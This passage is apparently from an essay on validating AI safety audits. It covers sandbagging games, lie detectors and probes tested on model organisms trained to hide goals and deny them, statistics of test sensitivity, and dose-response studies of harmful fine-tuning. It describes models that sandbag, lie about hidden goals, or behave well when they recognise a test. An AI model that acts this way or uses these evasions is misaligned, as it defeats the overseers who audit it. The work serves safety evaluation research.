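In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added clean models, and the results were much worse. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, so the researchers could confirm that the ability was still there. The three clean models kept their full ability, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the investigators.

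The investigators, or blue team, had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were sandbagging. They caught one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly flagged all three clean models. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified three of the five models wrongly. Taylor and colleagues note that they can't estimate detection rates from so few models and a single blue team. Even so, the game shows that investigators can mistake harmless oddities for sandbagging.

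Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times. They built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model and then submitted up to ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if a judge model decided that any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool.

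All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with these detection rates. An agent allowed ten guesses might sometimes name a behaviour just because it is a common concern. Running the agent on the untrained base model would show how often this happens. One tool, which alters a model's internal processing to make it more honest, produced false leads in the audits because it often caused models to report faults they did not have. With this tool, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

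### Does the control have the trait?

Lie detectors are also hard to check, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe it is blue, may have changed its belief, or may have learned a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One model that was supposed to secretly believe its user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

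They then trained 13 organisms that reveal the belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One used feminine forms when translating a sentence into French because it believed the user was a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

Cooney and colleagues tried four detectors on these organisms and on models that they had only instructed to lie. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Random guessing scores 0.50. Three of the detectors used signals such as the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Their median scores were 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. An evaluator who had checked these detectors only on instructed lies would have greatly overestimated how well they detect trained ones.

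The fourth detector, a judge model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained organisms. This is partly because of how Cooney and colleagues chose their controls. They kept examples in which the belief was visible in the reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage.

Cooney and colleagues also rechecked an earlier detector by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. The released code set the alarm threshold incorrectly. After Cooney and colleagues corrected it, the detector caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

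Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had more success with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained the probes on a much larger and more varied collection of true and false statements, and tested them on seven model organisms from Cooney and colleagues and an eighth that they built themselves. Each organism denied having particular hidden goals, and a denial was a lie if the organism had that goal and honest otherwise.

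The table gives the share of lies that the most flexible probe caught with its threshold set to allow at most 2% false alarms. The last column gives a simple baseline for the probe, based on the organism's own odds of admitting versus denying the lie when asked whether it answered truthfully.

| What the organism does and denies | Lies caught by the probe | Lies caught by the organism's own odds |
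|---|---|---|
| Steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 50% | 35% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 48% | 74% |
| Gives only praise to Anthropic researchers | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 37% | 28% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 17% | 43% |
| Underperforms on maths questions in English | 5% | 6% |
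| Median | 40% | 39% |

In this setting, the probe's median result was no better than that of the much simpler baseline, though the two did well on different organisms. The probe's improvement over the earlier detectors also depends on the measure. In the median organism, the new probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer about 91% of the time, compared with 75% for the better of the earlier detectors. But the new probe catches 40% of lies with 2% false alarms, which gives a balanced accuracy of (40 + 98)/2 = 69%, not far above the 65% of the best earlier probe. The comparison is rough because the two studies set their thresholds differently and used partly different organisms.

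The 2% comes from honest denials by the same organisms about goals they did not have, so it is not a false-alarm rate on clean models. These denials are a well-matched control because the model is the same and only the truth of the denial changes. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold with answers they knew to be honest, and an evaluator testing an unfamiliar model could not be sure which answers were honest.

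The result for the maths organism may reflect a flaw in the control as much as a flaw in the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the organism did not believe it had a hidden goal when it denied having one. When they added an example of its underperformance to the conversation, the probe gave the lie the higher score 93% of the time, up from 63%. Evaluators therefore have to examine the organism before they conclude that a test that missed a planted trait is at fault.

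### Three criteria for a model organism

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three criteria for such an examination, each of which compares the organism with its base model.

Training must have instilled the behaviour in the model organism, which should display it often when the trigger is present and rarely when the trigger is absent. Wang and colleagues trained medical models with biases, including one towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. They also tested for this bias in cases without the trigger, because a model that gave the diagnosis to everyone would look fully trained if tested only on women.

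Training must leave the organism's general ability intact. Wang and colleagues measure this with a test of knowledge and with a judge model's ratings of ordinary conversation. They give the example of an organism that other researchers had trained to answer only yes or no when asked whether a customer should buy a car. It gave no explanation when asked for one. Auditors would normally begin by questioning a model, so failing to find this organism's rule is little evidence of how they would do with a model that can hold a conversation.

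Finally, the outputs must look natural. Wang and colleagues use a judge model to classify written reasoning as the organism's or the base model's, and accuracy near 50% means that it can't distinguish them. They also check whether the organism's activations on unrelated text reveal the subject of its training. If so, a tool that reads activations could find the trait much more easily than it would in a real case.

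Earlier projects mostly checked only the first criterion. All eleven that Wang and colleagues list measured how often the organism showed its behaviour. Four fully reported a test of general knowledge, and none fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation. One fully reported whether the reasoning looked natural, and another fully reported whether the activations did. Wang and colleagues credit both Marks and colleagues and *AuditBench* with only the first criterion, although *AuditBench* also reports some checks for unintended behaviours and for damage to instruction-following.

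These omissions could change the conclusions of an audit. Across 19 existing organisms, one tool for reading activations revealed the planted trait more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, so a damaged organism could make a good tool look weak. In the medical models, the tool that Wang and colleagues used found more signs of the racial bias in organisms with better medical accuracy, but fewer signs of the gender bias in organisms that conversed better. These are only correlations, and they give evaluators no simple way to correct for a damaged organism.

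Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the organism's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with those of the base model. In one organism with an age bias, going a fifth of the way back left the bias about as frequent. Going two-fifths of the way back weakened it too much. (Researchers can also weaken a trait on purpose, as a pharmacologist lowers a dose, to find the smallest amount a test detects.)

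### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a test detects the planted trait in ten out of ten good model organisms. Its sensitivity, the share of cases with the trait that it detects, could still be well below 100%. If the sensitivity is s and the cases are independent, the chance of ten detections is s¹⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

s = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

Ten out of ten therefore gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on sensitivity of about 74%.

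The evaluators also need to know the test's specificity, the share of clean models that it clears. By the same arithmetic, if the test clears all of ten clean models, the evaluators can conclude only that its specificity is at least 74%. To support a figure of at least 95%, they would need 59 clean models without a false alarm. None of the auditing games described above included anywhere near that many.

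Suppose the specificity is 95% anyway, and that before the test the evaluators think there is a 10% chance that their new model has the trait. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have it and 900 would not. With a sensitivity of 74%, the test would miss 26 of the 100, and it would correctly clear 855 of the 900. A model that passes is then one of 881, of which 26 have the trait:

26 / (26 + 855) ≈ 3%

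So a clean result lowers the chance of the trait from 10% to about 3%.

Suppose the test detects 74% of planted traits but only 30% of traits that arise naturally in training. It would miss 70 of the 100 models that have the trait, and the chance that a passing model has the trait would be 70/(70 + 855), or about 8%. The evaluators would have learned very little from the pass, even though their test had detected every positive control.

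False alarms matter more when the test flags a model. At 74% sensitivity, the test would flag 74 models with the trait and 45 without it, so a flagged model would have about a 62% chance of having the trait. At 30% sensitivity, that chance would be 40%.

The 74% figure assumes that the ten cases are independent. Ten model organisms made from one base model by one method may share whatever makes them easy to detect. In that case, the ten successes are closer to one independent success than to ten.

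### Planted traits and natural ones

Nobody knows how much less sensitive tests are to natural traits than to planted ones, but sensitivity can depend heavily on how a trait is planted. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in different ways. Averaged across tools, their auditing agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from demonstrations and been trained more strongly not to confess. The researchers warn that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, so their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

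Cooney and colleagues point out that to prove a model organism is lying, researchers must show that it believes something other than what it says, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build controls for lying only from lies that they can detect in at least one setting. A sensitivity estimated from these controls leaves out the lies that no existing method can reveal, which would worry an evaluator most.

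Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so these models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that works out for itself that it should do badly on a test might be easier to catch, if its reasoning reveals this, or harder, if it adapts to what the investigators try.

Evaluators can check a test on some traits that researchers did not plant. Hollinsworth and colleagues used models developed in China that make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. On all but the smallest model, their probes scored a random false answer higher than a random truthful one at least 98% of the time. This is evidence that probes can find traits researchers have not planted. But a judge model had first removed every answer that was not clearly false or clearly truthful, which made the task easier. A developer's political line is also fairly well known,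 and a probe that detects it might miss a goal that nobody knows to look for.

### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that the new model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which frontier models behaved differently when being evaluated.

Suppose a test detects 74% of planted traits. A new model has such a trait, but it recognises the test 60% of the time and then behaves well. The test can detect the trait only in the other 40% of cases, so its sensitivity for this model is 0.74 × 0.40, or about 30%, the figure that raised the remaining risk from 3% to 8% above. To reveal this problem, evaluators would need organisms that recognise tests, however many others they added. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that other researchers have made some.

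The circumstances of a test can affect a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't recognise the test. The model organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues built recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, when its instructions say that the user is a business customer, and behaves normally when they say that the user is on the free plan. The two sets of instructions differ in one line. When asked about renting or buying computing hardware, the model recommended Bird Labs to business customers in 158 of 159 cases and to free users in none.

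When the model organism denied the goal to business customers, the probe flagged 94% of the lies. When it gave similar denials to free users, the probe flagged 2%, about the rate that the threshold allows for honest answers. The low rate may well be correct, since the model has no such goal in that setting. But an auditor who tested only the free plan would report no deception and miss the lies told to business customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that probing a model before release may find nothing if the harmful side of its character is inactive at the time.

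### The case for relying on imperfect tests

A developer who accepts all of this can still have good reason to use these assessments. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one, and think the weak hope remains plausible. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of many auditing tools, and investigators need only a moderate signal to decide where to look. The detector doesn't have to detect lying, as long as what it detects tends to accompany bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, suggest that capable AI investigators could help to audit new models before release.

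Evaluators can compensate for weak tests by using several that miss different things. If two tests each detect 30% of natural traits and clear 95% of clean models, and their errors are independent, both will miss a trait 49% of the time. A model that passes both will have the trait with a probability of about 6%, compared with 8% after one test. Using both also produces more false alarms, since nearly 10% of clean models would fail at least one. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the errors are not independent and the second test adds less.

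The *AuditBench* results give some support for combining tests. In 17 of 64 runs, an agent that could only chat with the models identified those that defer to users even when the users are wrong. With summaries from an automated auditing tool, it identified them in 41. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, however, the summaries reduced successes from 60 to 37. These figures again come without false-alarm rates on clean models.

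Ideally, a detector could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95% chance the model does not believe it has goal G. A developer might want to use such a claim to argue that a model is safe to release, though a model could probably have a goal without being aware of it. Suppose the evaluators start with a 10% chance that the model believes it has the goal, and the detector's specificity is 95%. To reach 95% confidence after a negative result, the detector would need to catch at least 55% of models with that belief. If the evaluators started at 50%, it would need to catch at least 95%. Cooney and colleagues judge that current lie detectors are far from supporting such claims.

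Developers can recover hidden abilities without identifying which models are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues trained each model on a single correct demonstration of the test task, which restored the full performance of every sandbagger. The training sometimes improved the clean models too, which caused false alarms when the blue team used it to detect sandbagging. That improvement is not a problem for a developer who only wants to know how much a model can do, because a clean model's higher score is also a better measure of its ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a short-term safeguard, but caution that models that had developed sandbagging on their own might not respond as readily as the password-locked models they tested.

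## How large must a change be before a test can detect it?

A test that reliably detects a strong planted trait may still miss a weak one. In the earlier example, a new model worked around its access controls in 12 of 100 runs and its predecessor in 11. The evaluators have to work out how large a gap they could expect that comparison to detect.

This depends on the standard error, which measures how far a measured difference typically lies from the true one by chance. If two models break the rule at true rates p₁ and p₂, and the evaluators run each of them n times, the standard error of the difference is

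SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With 100 runs each and both rates near 11.5%, it is about 4.5 percentage points.

Evaluators usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 8.8 points here. Two identical models would differ that much only about 5% of the time. But a true difference of exactly 8.8 points would still escape the evaluators half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. For them to detect a difference 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives the minimum detectable difference:

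minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE

For the two batches of 100 runs, that is about 12.6 points. If the new model's true rate were 22%, double its predecessor's 11%, the evaluators would fail to find a significant difference more than 40% of the time. They would be more likely to detect a rise from 2% to 12%, because measured rates vary less when the true rate is near zero. The standard error of the difference would then be 3.5 points, so the 10-point gap would be about 2.8 standard errors.

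The 80% is only a convention. An evaluator who thinks a missed danger is worse than a false alarm might prefer 95%, which makes the minimum detectable difference 1.29 times as large for the same test. Halving that difference takes four times as many runs. Comparing models on rare behaviors requires especially large samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

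### Asking both models the same questions

Evaluators can often lower the standard error by giving both models the same questions and averaging the difference in their scores on each question. A question that is hard for both models then no longer adds noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes this noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from the noise of a model answering the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the second kind.

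The two methods work best together. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and Wang estimates that a gap between two typical models on it must reach about 11 points to be significant if evaluators use neither method. The gap must reach 8 points if they use one of them, and only 2 to 4 points if they use both. (The minimum detectable difference is about 1.4 times each of these figures, because it requires 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96.)

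How much pairing helps depends on how often the models disagree. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, provides no evidence about which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses an approximation based on this:

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(d/n)

Here n is the number of questions and d is the share of them that exactly one of the two models gets right. With 400 questions, the minimum detectable difference is 6.3 points when d is 20% and 3.1 points when d is 5%.

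Questions that resemble one another provide less information than their number suggests. If evaluators ask each question m times, or in m wordings, the variance of the result is larger than it would be for the same number of unrelated questions. It grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results on the same question. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI edits to code in the language R, reports design effects between 2.4 and 12.4 for 13 repeats of each task. At 12.4, the 13 repeats are worth little more than one. In the same study, a change of wording appeared to improve one model's results by 27.6 points, but the minimum detectable difference was 34.9. The researchers could neither establish an effect of that size nor rule it out.

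Many published rankings depend on score gaps too small for the tests to detect reliably. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied the 2.8-standard-error rule to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were below this threshold, and the count rose to six after accounting for the similarity of questions within a subject.

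Ranking many models also increases the chance of finding a false difference. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine models' scores on the older MMLU and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correcting for the 36 possible pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends paired and clustered standard errors to comparisons of multiple models.

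A test can sometimes detect a gap smaller than its minimum detectable difference, so evaluators who find a significant difference should look at its confidence interval. The minimum detectable difference is more useful when they find no significant difference, because it shows how large a gap they could have missed.

### Known losses in cheaper models

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how much quality a model loses when engineers make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights less precisely or skipping some of its layers. It combines paired comparisons with the kinds of controls expected in pharmacology. The main model tested was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and a judge model rated each response from 1 to 7.

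For each of 220 prompts, Kaplan sampled the unmodified model twice and each altered version once. An altered version's score was its rating minus the average of the two unmodified ratings. If there were only one unmodified response and it was unusually poor, every altered version would look good on that prompt. The scores of different versions on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.49 in a pilot that used one unmodified response, and this fell to 0.12 with two.

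The two unmodified responses also provided a null test, a comparison of two independent samples from the same unchanged model. Their true average difference is zero, however biased the judge is. The measured difference was −0.05 points (95% interval −0.18 to +0.08).

Kaplan added a second null test, using speculative decoding, to check his software. In speculative decoding, a faster model drafts the next few words and the full model checks them. Under the strict version of the checking rule, the output provably has the same distribution as the full model's own, so any real difference in ratings must come from a fault in the implementation. Kaplan says he found two such faults with this test during development. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the test gave a reading of −0.14 (interval −0.27 to −0.01), which he could not explain.

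Kaplan also included two positive controls. Both skipped the last 13 of the model's 28 layers and estimated part of what those layers would have computed. One also replaced its estimates with exact values every 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). In earlier tests, that control had lost 0.59 rating points and the other had lost 1.05. Kaplan recorded both figures as predictions before the new run.

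The new run gave losses of 1.07 and 1.67. The test detected both controls and ranked them correctly, but the effects were 1.8 and 1.6 times as large as predicted. Kaplan gives two reasons. The model had always chosen its most likely next token in the earlier tests, but in the new run it sampled each token from its predicted probabilities. He had also added 40 harder mathematics and programming problems, on which the two controls lost 2.54 and 3.29 points. By his breakdown, the average losses without these problems would have been about 0.74 and 1.30, so the added problems account for 60 to 70% of the excess over the predictions.

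By the FDA's standard for a QT study, effects so far from the expected size are a weakness. Controls this strong also don't show that the test can detect small losses. Scores against the two unmodified responses had a standard deviation of 0.84. With 220 prompts, the standard error is therefore 0.84/√220, or about 0.057, and the minimum detectable difference is about 0.16 points. A control with a known loss near 0.16 would test that figure.

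### Showing that a difference is small

A comparison that finds no significant difference may have used too few prompts to detect one. To claim that two versions are equivalent, evaluators choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant and check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that distance of zero. They use 90% because the claim combines two tests at the 5% level, one against a large loss and one against a large gain.

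Before the run, Kaplan set 0.3 rating points as the largest change that would be too small to matter. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 changed the average rating by +0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.12, so the 4-bit version passed. Storing them in 3 bits lowered the average rating by 0.70 points. The unexplained difference of −0.14 on Llama was significantly below zero but within the limit, so it counted as too small to matter.

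With fewer prompts, the data often establish neither a difference nor equivalence. On 40 Chinese prompts, the 4-bit version scored −0.16, and the 90% interval extended to about −0.38. Kaplan's breakdown by subject leaves this case undetermined, yet his conclusion calls the 4-bit version indistinguishable from the original at 0.3 points in every subject. He estimates that a 95% interval of ±0.2 points would require about 70 prompts, and one of ±0.05 points about 1,100.

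Evaluators can also reverse the procedure and report the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. This equivalence bound shows how large a difference could exist even though the test detected none, and readers can decide whether that is small enough.

### Doses of harmful advice

In October 2026, Kaplan applied the method to safety. He trained copies of two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful, which he calls the dose. The questions and the amount of training were the same for every copy. Each higher dose kept the harmful answers from the lower doses and replaced more of the correct ones. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of medical training itself.

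The main test had 30 question stems about self-interest, each in six wordings, and another language model classified each reply as acceptable or not. To estimate the uncertainty, Kaplan repeatedly drew 30 stems at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference each time. Because he drew whole stems rather than single wordings, the spread of the results reflects the number of stems and doesn't count six wordings of one question as six independent questions.

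Every copy answered every question twice, so comparing its two sets of answers gave a null test. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 configurations, the 5% expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 of 40 for questions about whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and in none of 40 for harmful requests.

Forty comparisons are too few to establish the false-alarm rate precisely, because 2 in 40 would be unsurprising if the true rate were 2% or 10%. The null test also covers only the noise between two samples from one trained copy, and a second training run on the same data could produce a somewhat different model. Kaplan repeated three of his runs with a new random seed, and each pair agreed within its intervals. But the two Llama copies trained entirely on harmful answers gave drops of 30.6 and 25.3 points.

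With reasoning on, Qwen gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time, which left little room for variation, so the test could detect a change as small as about 3 points. With reasoning off, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 8 points, and for Llama, which has no reasoning mode, it was 8.3 to 10.8 points. For a third set of 35 harmful requests, each asked in only one wording, it was 11 to 23 points.

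Because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of stems, an evaluator can estimate the cost of a finer test. If 30 stems detect 6.5 points, detecting 5 takes

30 × (6.5/5)² ≈ 51 stems

At the other end of the range, where 30 stems can detect only changes of at least 10.8 points, it takes about 140 stems. Kaplan calculated these limits after the experiments and did not design his tests to meet them.

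More questions help detect a change only if they concern the behavior that changed. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behavior in a copy trained only on harmful advice. The copy's overall score changed by −2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, which is not a detectable change. But its score on self-interest fell by about 18 points. A result chosen for its size is likely to be exaggerated, so he wrote new questions about self-interest, and on those the drop was 12 points.

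### How much noise comes from the judge?

An evaluator could spend money on more questions or a better judge. To find out which would help more, Kaplan divided the noise into parts. He had the classifier rescore the same replies to measure how often its scores changed, and used the null test to measure the randomness of the models. The rest came from question-to-question variation in the real differences between copies.

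In six comparisons on self-interest, the classifier accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability and the models' randomness for 73 to 96%. In the September study, the judge accounted for 8 to 12%. Kaplan concludes that adding questions would improve precision much more than using a better judge.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Three judge models rated 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. About 44% of the variance in the average score came from some judges being stricter overall. Another 17% came from disagreements over particular responses, and 12% from judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions. In this analysis and another of political ideology, standard errors that ignored such sources were 53 to 70% too small.

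Both findings can be correct because Kaplan measures how consistently one judge repeats its own ratings, while Messing measures how much the score would change with a different judge. When the same judge scores two versions of a model, its general strictness cancels out of the comparison, so Messing's correction does not fully apply to the difference between their scores. But asking more questions won't reduce the judge's bias against a kind of answer that only one version gives.

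Kaplan partly checked for this in September by having a second judge rate some of the responses. The second judge ranked the versions in the same order as the first, but its ratings were 0.36 points lower on average, more than his limit for equivalence. An evaluator who used one judge for the old version and the other for the new could therefore find a loss where none existed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that even a newer version of the same judge can shift the scores.

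### The same model with reasoning on and off

The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers on self-interest fell, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
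| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning off, Qwen's answers became steadily worse as the dose of harmful answers rose, although the 4.7-point drop at 25% was too small for the test to distinguish from zero. With reasoning on, the test detected no change until the dose reached 90%.

An evaluator who tested the 75% copy only with reasoning on would have had good statistical grounds for calling it unchanged. The drop was 1.2 points, and the equivalence bound was 2.9, within the 5 points that Kaplan uses as a reference. He did not fix the 5-point reference in advance, and the bound leaves out some variation between servers. But with reasoning off, the same copy showed the 30-point drop described earlier.

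The test missed the change when reasoning was on, even though it was more precise in that setting. A small standard error means that repeated measurements would agree, but a change in the model may still not show up in the answers the evaluator collects.

Kaplan tried to find out how reasoning hid the change. Allowing the model only 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop at 75% from 20.9 points to 4.7. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence reduced it from 22.9 to about 15, though this result is less certain. Reasoning may hide the change because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers without it. Reasoning may also allow the model's original safety training to influence its answers again. A third possibility is that when close to 100% of answers are acceptable, there is little room for differences, but Kaplan thinks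 this effect is too small to hide 30 points.

The label "reasoning on" also leaves out how the test handles replies that run out of tokens. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded any reply in which the model ran out of tokens before answering, and asked again. When he instead stopped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% copy showed a small but detectable drop of 4.4 points. The change may have affected the longest deliberations more, and his first procedure had removed those.

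A calibration holds only for the configuration evaluators used, because changing the reasoning limit, the harness or the questions may change both the noise and how much of the trait appears in the answers. After such a change, they need to repeat the null test to check the noise and the positive controls to check how much of the trait appears.

The contrast between 1.2 and 30.4 points is far too large to be sampling noise, but it comes from two small open models and one author. Kaplan reviewed the questions himself, and only he and an AI assistant checked the classifier's labels. Most doses had a single training run, including the 90% dose, where the change first became detectable with reasoning on. All the questions were in chat form, so the results may not apply to agents that use tools. He also didn't test a model that hides its behavior on purpose. It isn't known whether reasoning conceals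 changes over such a wide range of doses in larger models.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) also uses planted changes to test a system that compares two models and proposes descriptions of how their behavior differs. The researchers gave one model each of 36 known personas in turn and checked whether the descriptions identified the persona. Descriptions that matched also distinguished the two models' answers well. But a run counted as a success if any of up to 35 descriptions matched, so some successes could be lucky guesses.

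### Can doses be compared across models?

Pharmacologists assign a relative potency to two preparations only if the ratio of equally effective doses is the same along the whole dose-response curve. Kaplan's data allow a rough version of this check.

Llama's answers on self-interest fell by 18.6, 26.5 and 30.6 points at doses of 75%, 90% and 100%. Linear interpolation between the points on Qwen's curve with reasoning off gives the same drops at doses of about 56%, 69% and 76%. Llama needed about 1.3 times Qwen's dose for each drop, as if the harmful advice were weaker for Llama by a constant factor.

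This factor does not carry over to other behavior. Kaplan also asked the copies new medical questions and counted harmful answers. At the same three doses, 26%, 40% and 53% of Llama's answers were harmful. Qwen with reasoning off would need doses of about 51%, 72% and 97% to reach those rates. The ratio between the two models' doses falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so no single number describes the relative strength of the dose.

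The ratio between Qwen's two settings changes even more. A 75% dose with reasoning on had about the same effect as a 6% dose with reasoning off, a ratio of 12. At 100%, the ratio was only 2.3. These estimates are all rough. For example, using Llama's second training run at 100% would raise the self-interest ratio from 1.3 to 1.5.

The size of the change also depends on the type of harmful advice. On Qwen with reasoning on, training on risky financial advice lowered the rate of acceptable answers about self-interest by 6 points, half the effect of harmful medical advice. On Llama, financial advice lowered it by 41 points, compared with 31 for medical advice. An evaluator therefore can't assume that training sets ranked by strength on one model will rank the same way on another.

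The percentage of harmful answers also doesn't fully describe the dose. In Kaplan's design, 75% means 4,500 harmful answers and 1,500 correct ones. He used only one size of training set, so the results don't show whether the effect depends on the number of harmful answers, their share, or the number of correct answers that remain. A laboratory that trained on 60,000 examples, 75% of them harmful, would use ten times as many harmful answers as Kaplan did.

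Researchers can instead measure what has changed inside the model, as drug researchers measure a drug's concentration in the blood. Kaplan read the models' activations for signs of power-seeking. At a dose of 75%, this reading had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100% in Qwen and 94% of the way in Llama. With reasoning off, behavior on self-interest had moved 71% of the way in Qwen but only 61% in Llama. Training Qwen on correct advice alone did not make its behavior worse, but it moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful content moved it beyond that point. The reading showed that training had changed the model, but was a poor guide to whether the change was harmful.

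Another option is to define the dose by its effect. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) strengthened traits such as sycophancy by altering a model's activations while it wrote. A numerical setting controls the strength of the change, but the same setting can produce very different amounts of a trait in different models, or of different traits in one model. They therefore measured a separate curve of score against setting for each model and trait, and used it to find the setting for a requested score between 0 and 100.

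When one model was set to produce sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, its average scores on new questions were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across three models and seven traits, the average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points, counting only the targets that the calibration curves showed to be reachable (14 to 22 of 28 for each model). Updating the component that alters the activations also made the old calibration obsolete. The setting needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87.

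With these curves, a researcher can ask for "60 points of sycophancy" from different models and get roughly similar amounts, as measured by one judge on one set of questions. The unit depends on that judge and those questions, much as the first unit of insulin depended on the rabbit used to test it. With a different judge or set of questions, the 60 points might come out as 40 or 80.

The choice of questions can change a measured rate of misalignment several times over. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites earlier work on models trained to write insecure code, which gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Nadaf also took a model with 14 billion weights and gradually strengthened a pattern of activations associated with reckless personas. The share of misaligned answers rose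 to 45.4%, while a random change of the same size had no such effect. Nadaf compares each result only with its own control, not with rates from other sets of questions.

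## Which model should serve as the reference?

Kaplan measured the effect of harmful advice by comparing each trained copy with a copy trained only on correct advice. If he had compared them with the original model instead, one of the effects, a loss of refusals, would have looked 50% larger. Researchers can answer a different question with each possible reference model, and each leaves confounds (other causes that could produce the same difference).

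| Reference model | Question it answers | Confounds it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The unmodified model | How much has the model changed in total? | Side effects of retraining, whatever the data |
| The same model retrained on harmless data | How much of the change comes from the content of the data? | Differences in style between the two data sets, luck in either training run |
| The developer's previous model | Is the new release better or worse than the one it replaces? | Differences in skill, training that resembles the test |
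| A version without refusal training | How much do refusals lower the score? | Damage done by removing the refusals |
| A competitor's model | How does the model compare with the alternatives? | Harnesses, prompts and safeguards that favour one side |
| A fixed open-weight model | Has the test changed, and can others repeat the comparison? | Differences in how evaluators run it, growing distance from new models |
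| A panel of several models | Is the model unusual for its kind? | The choice of panel members |

### Measuring a loss of refusals

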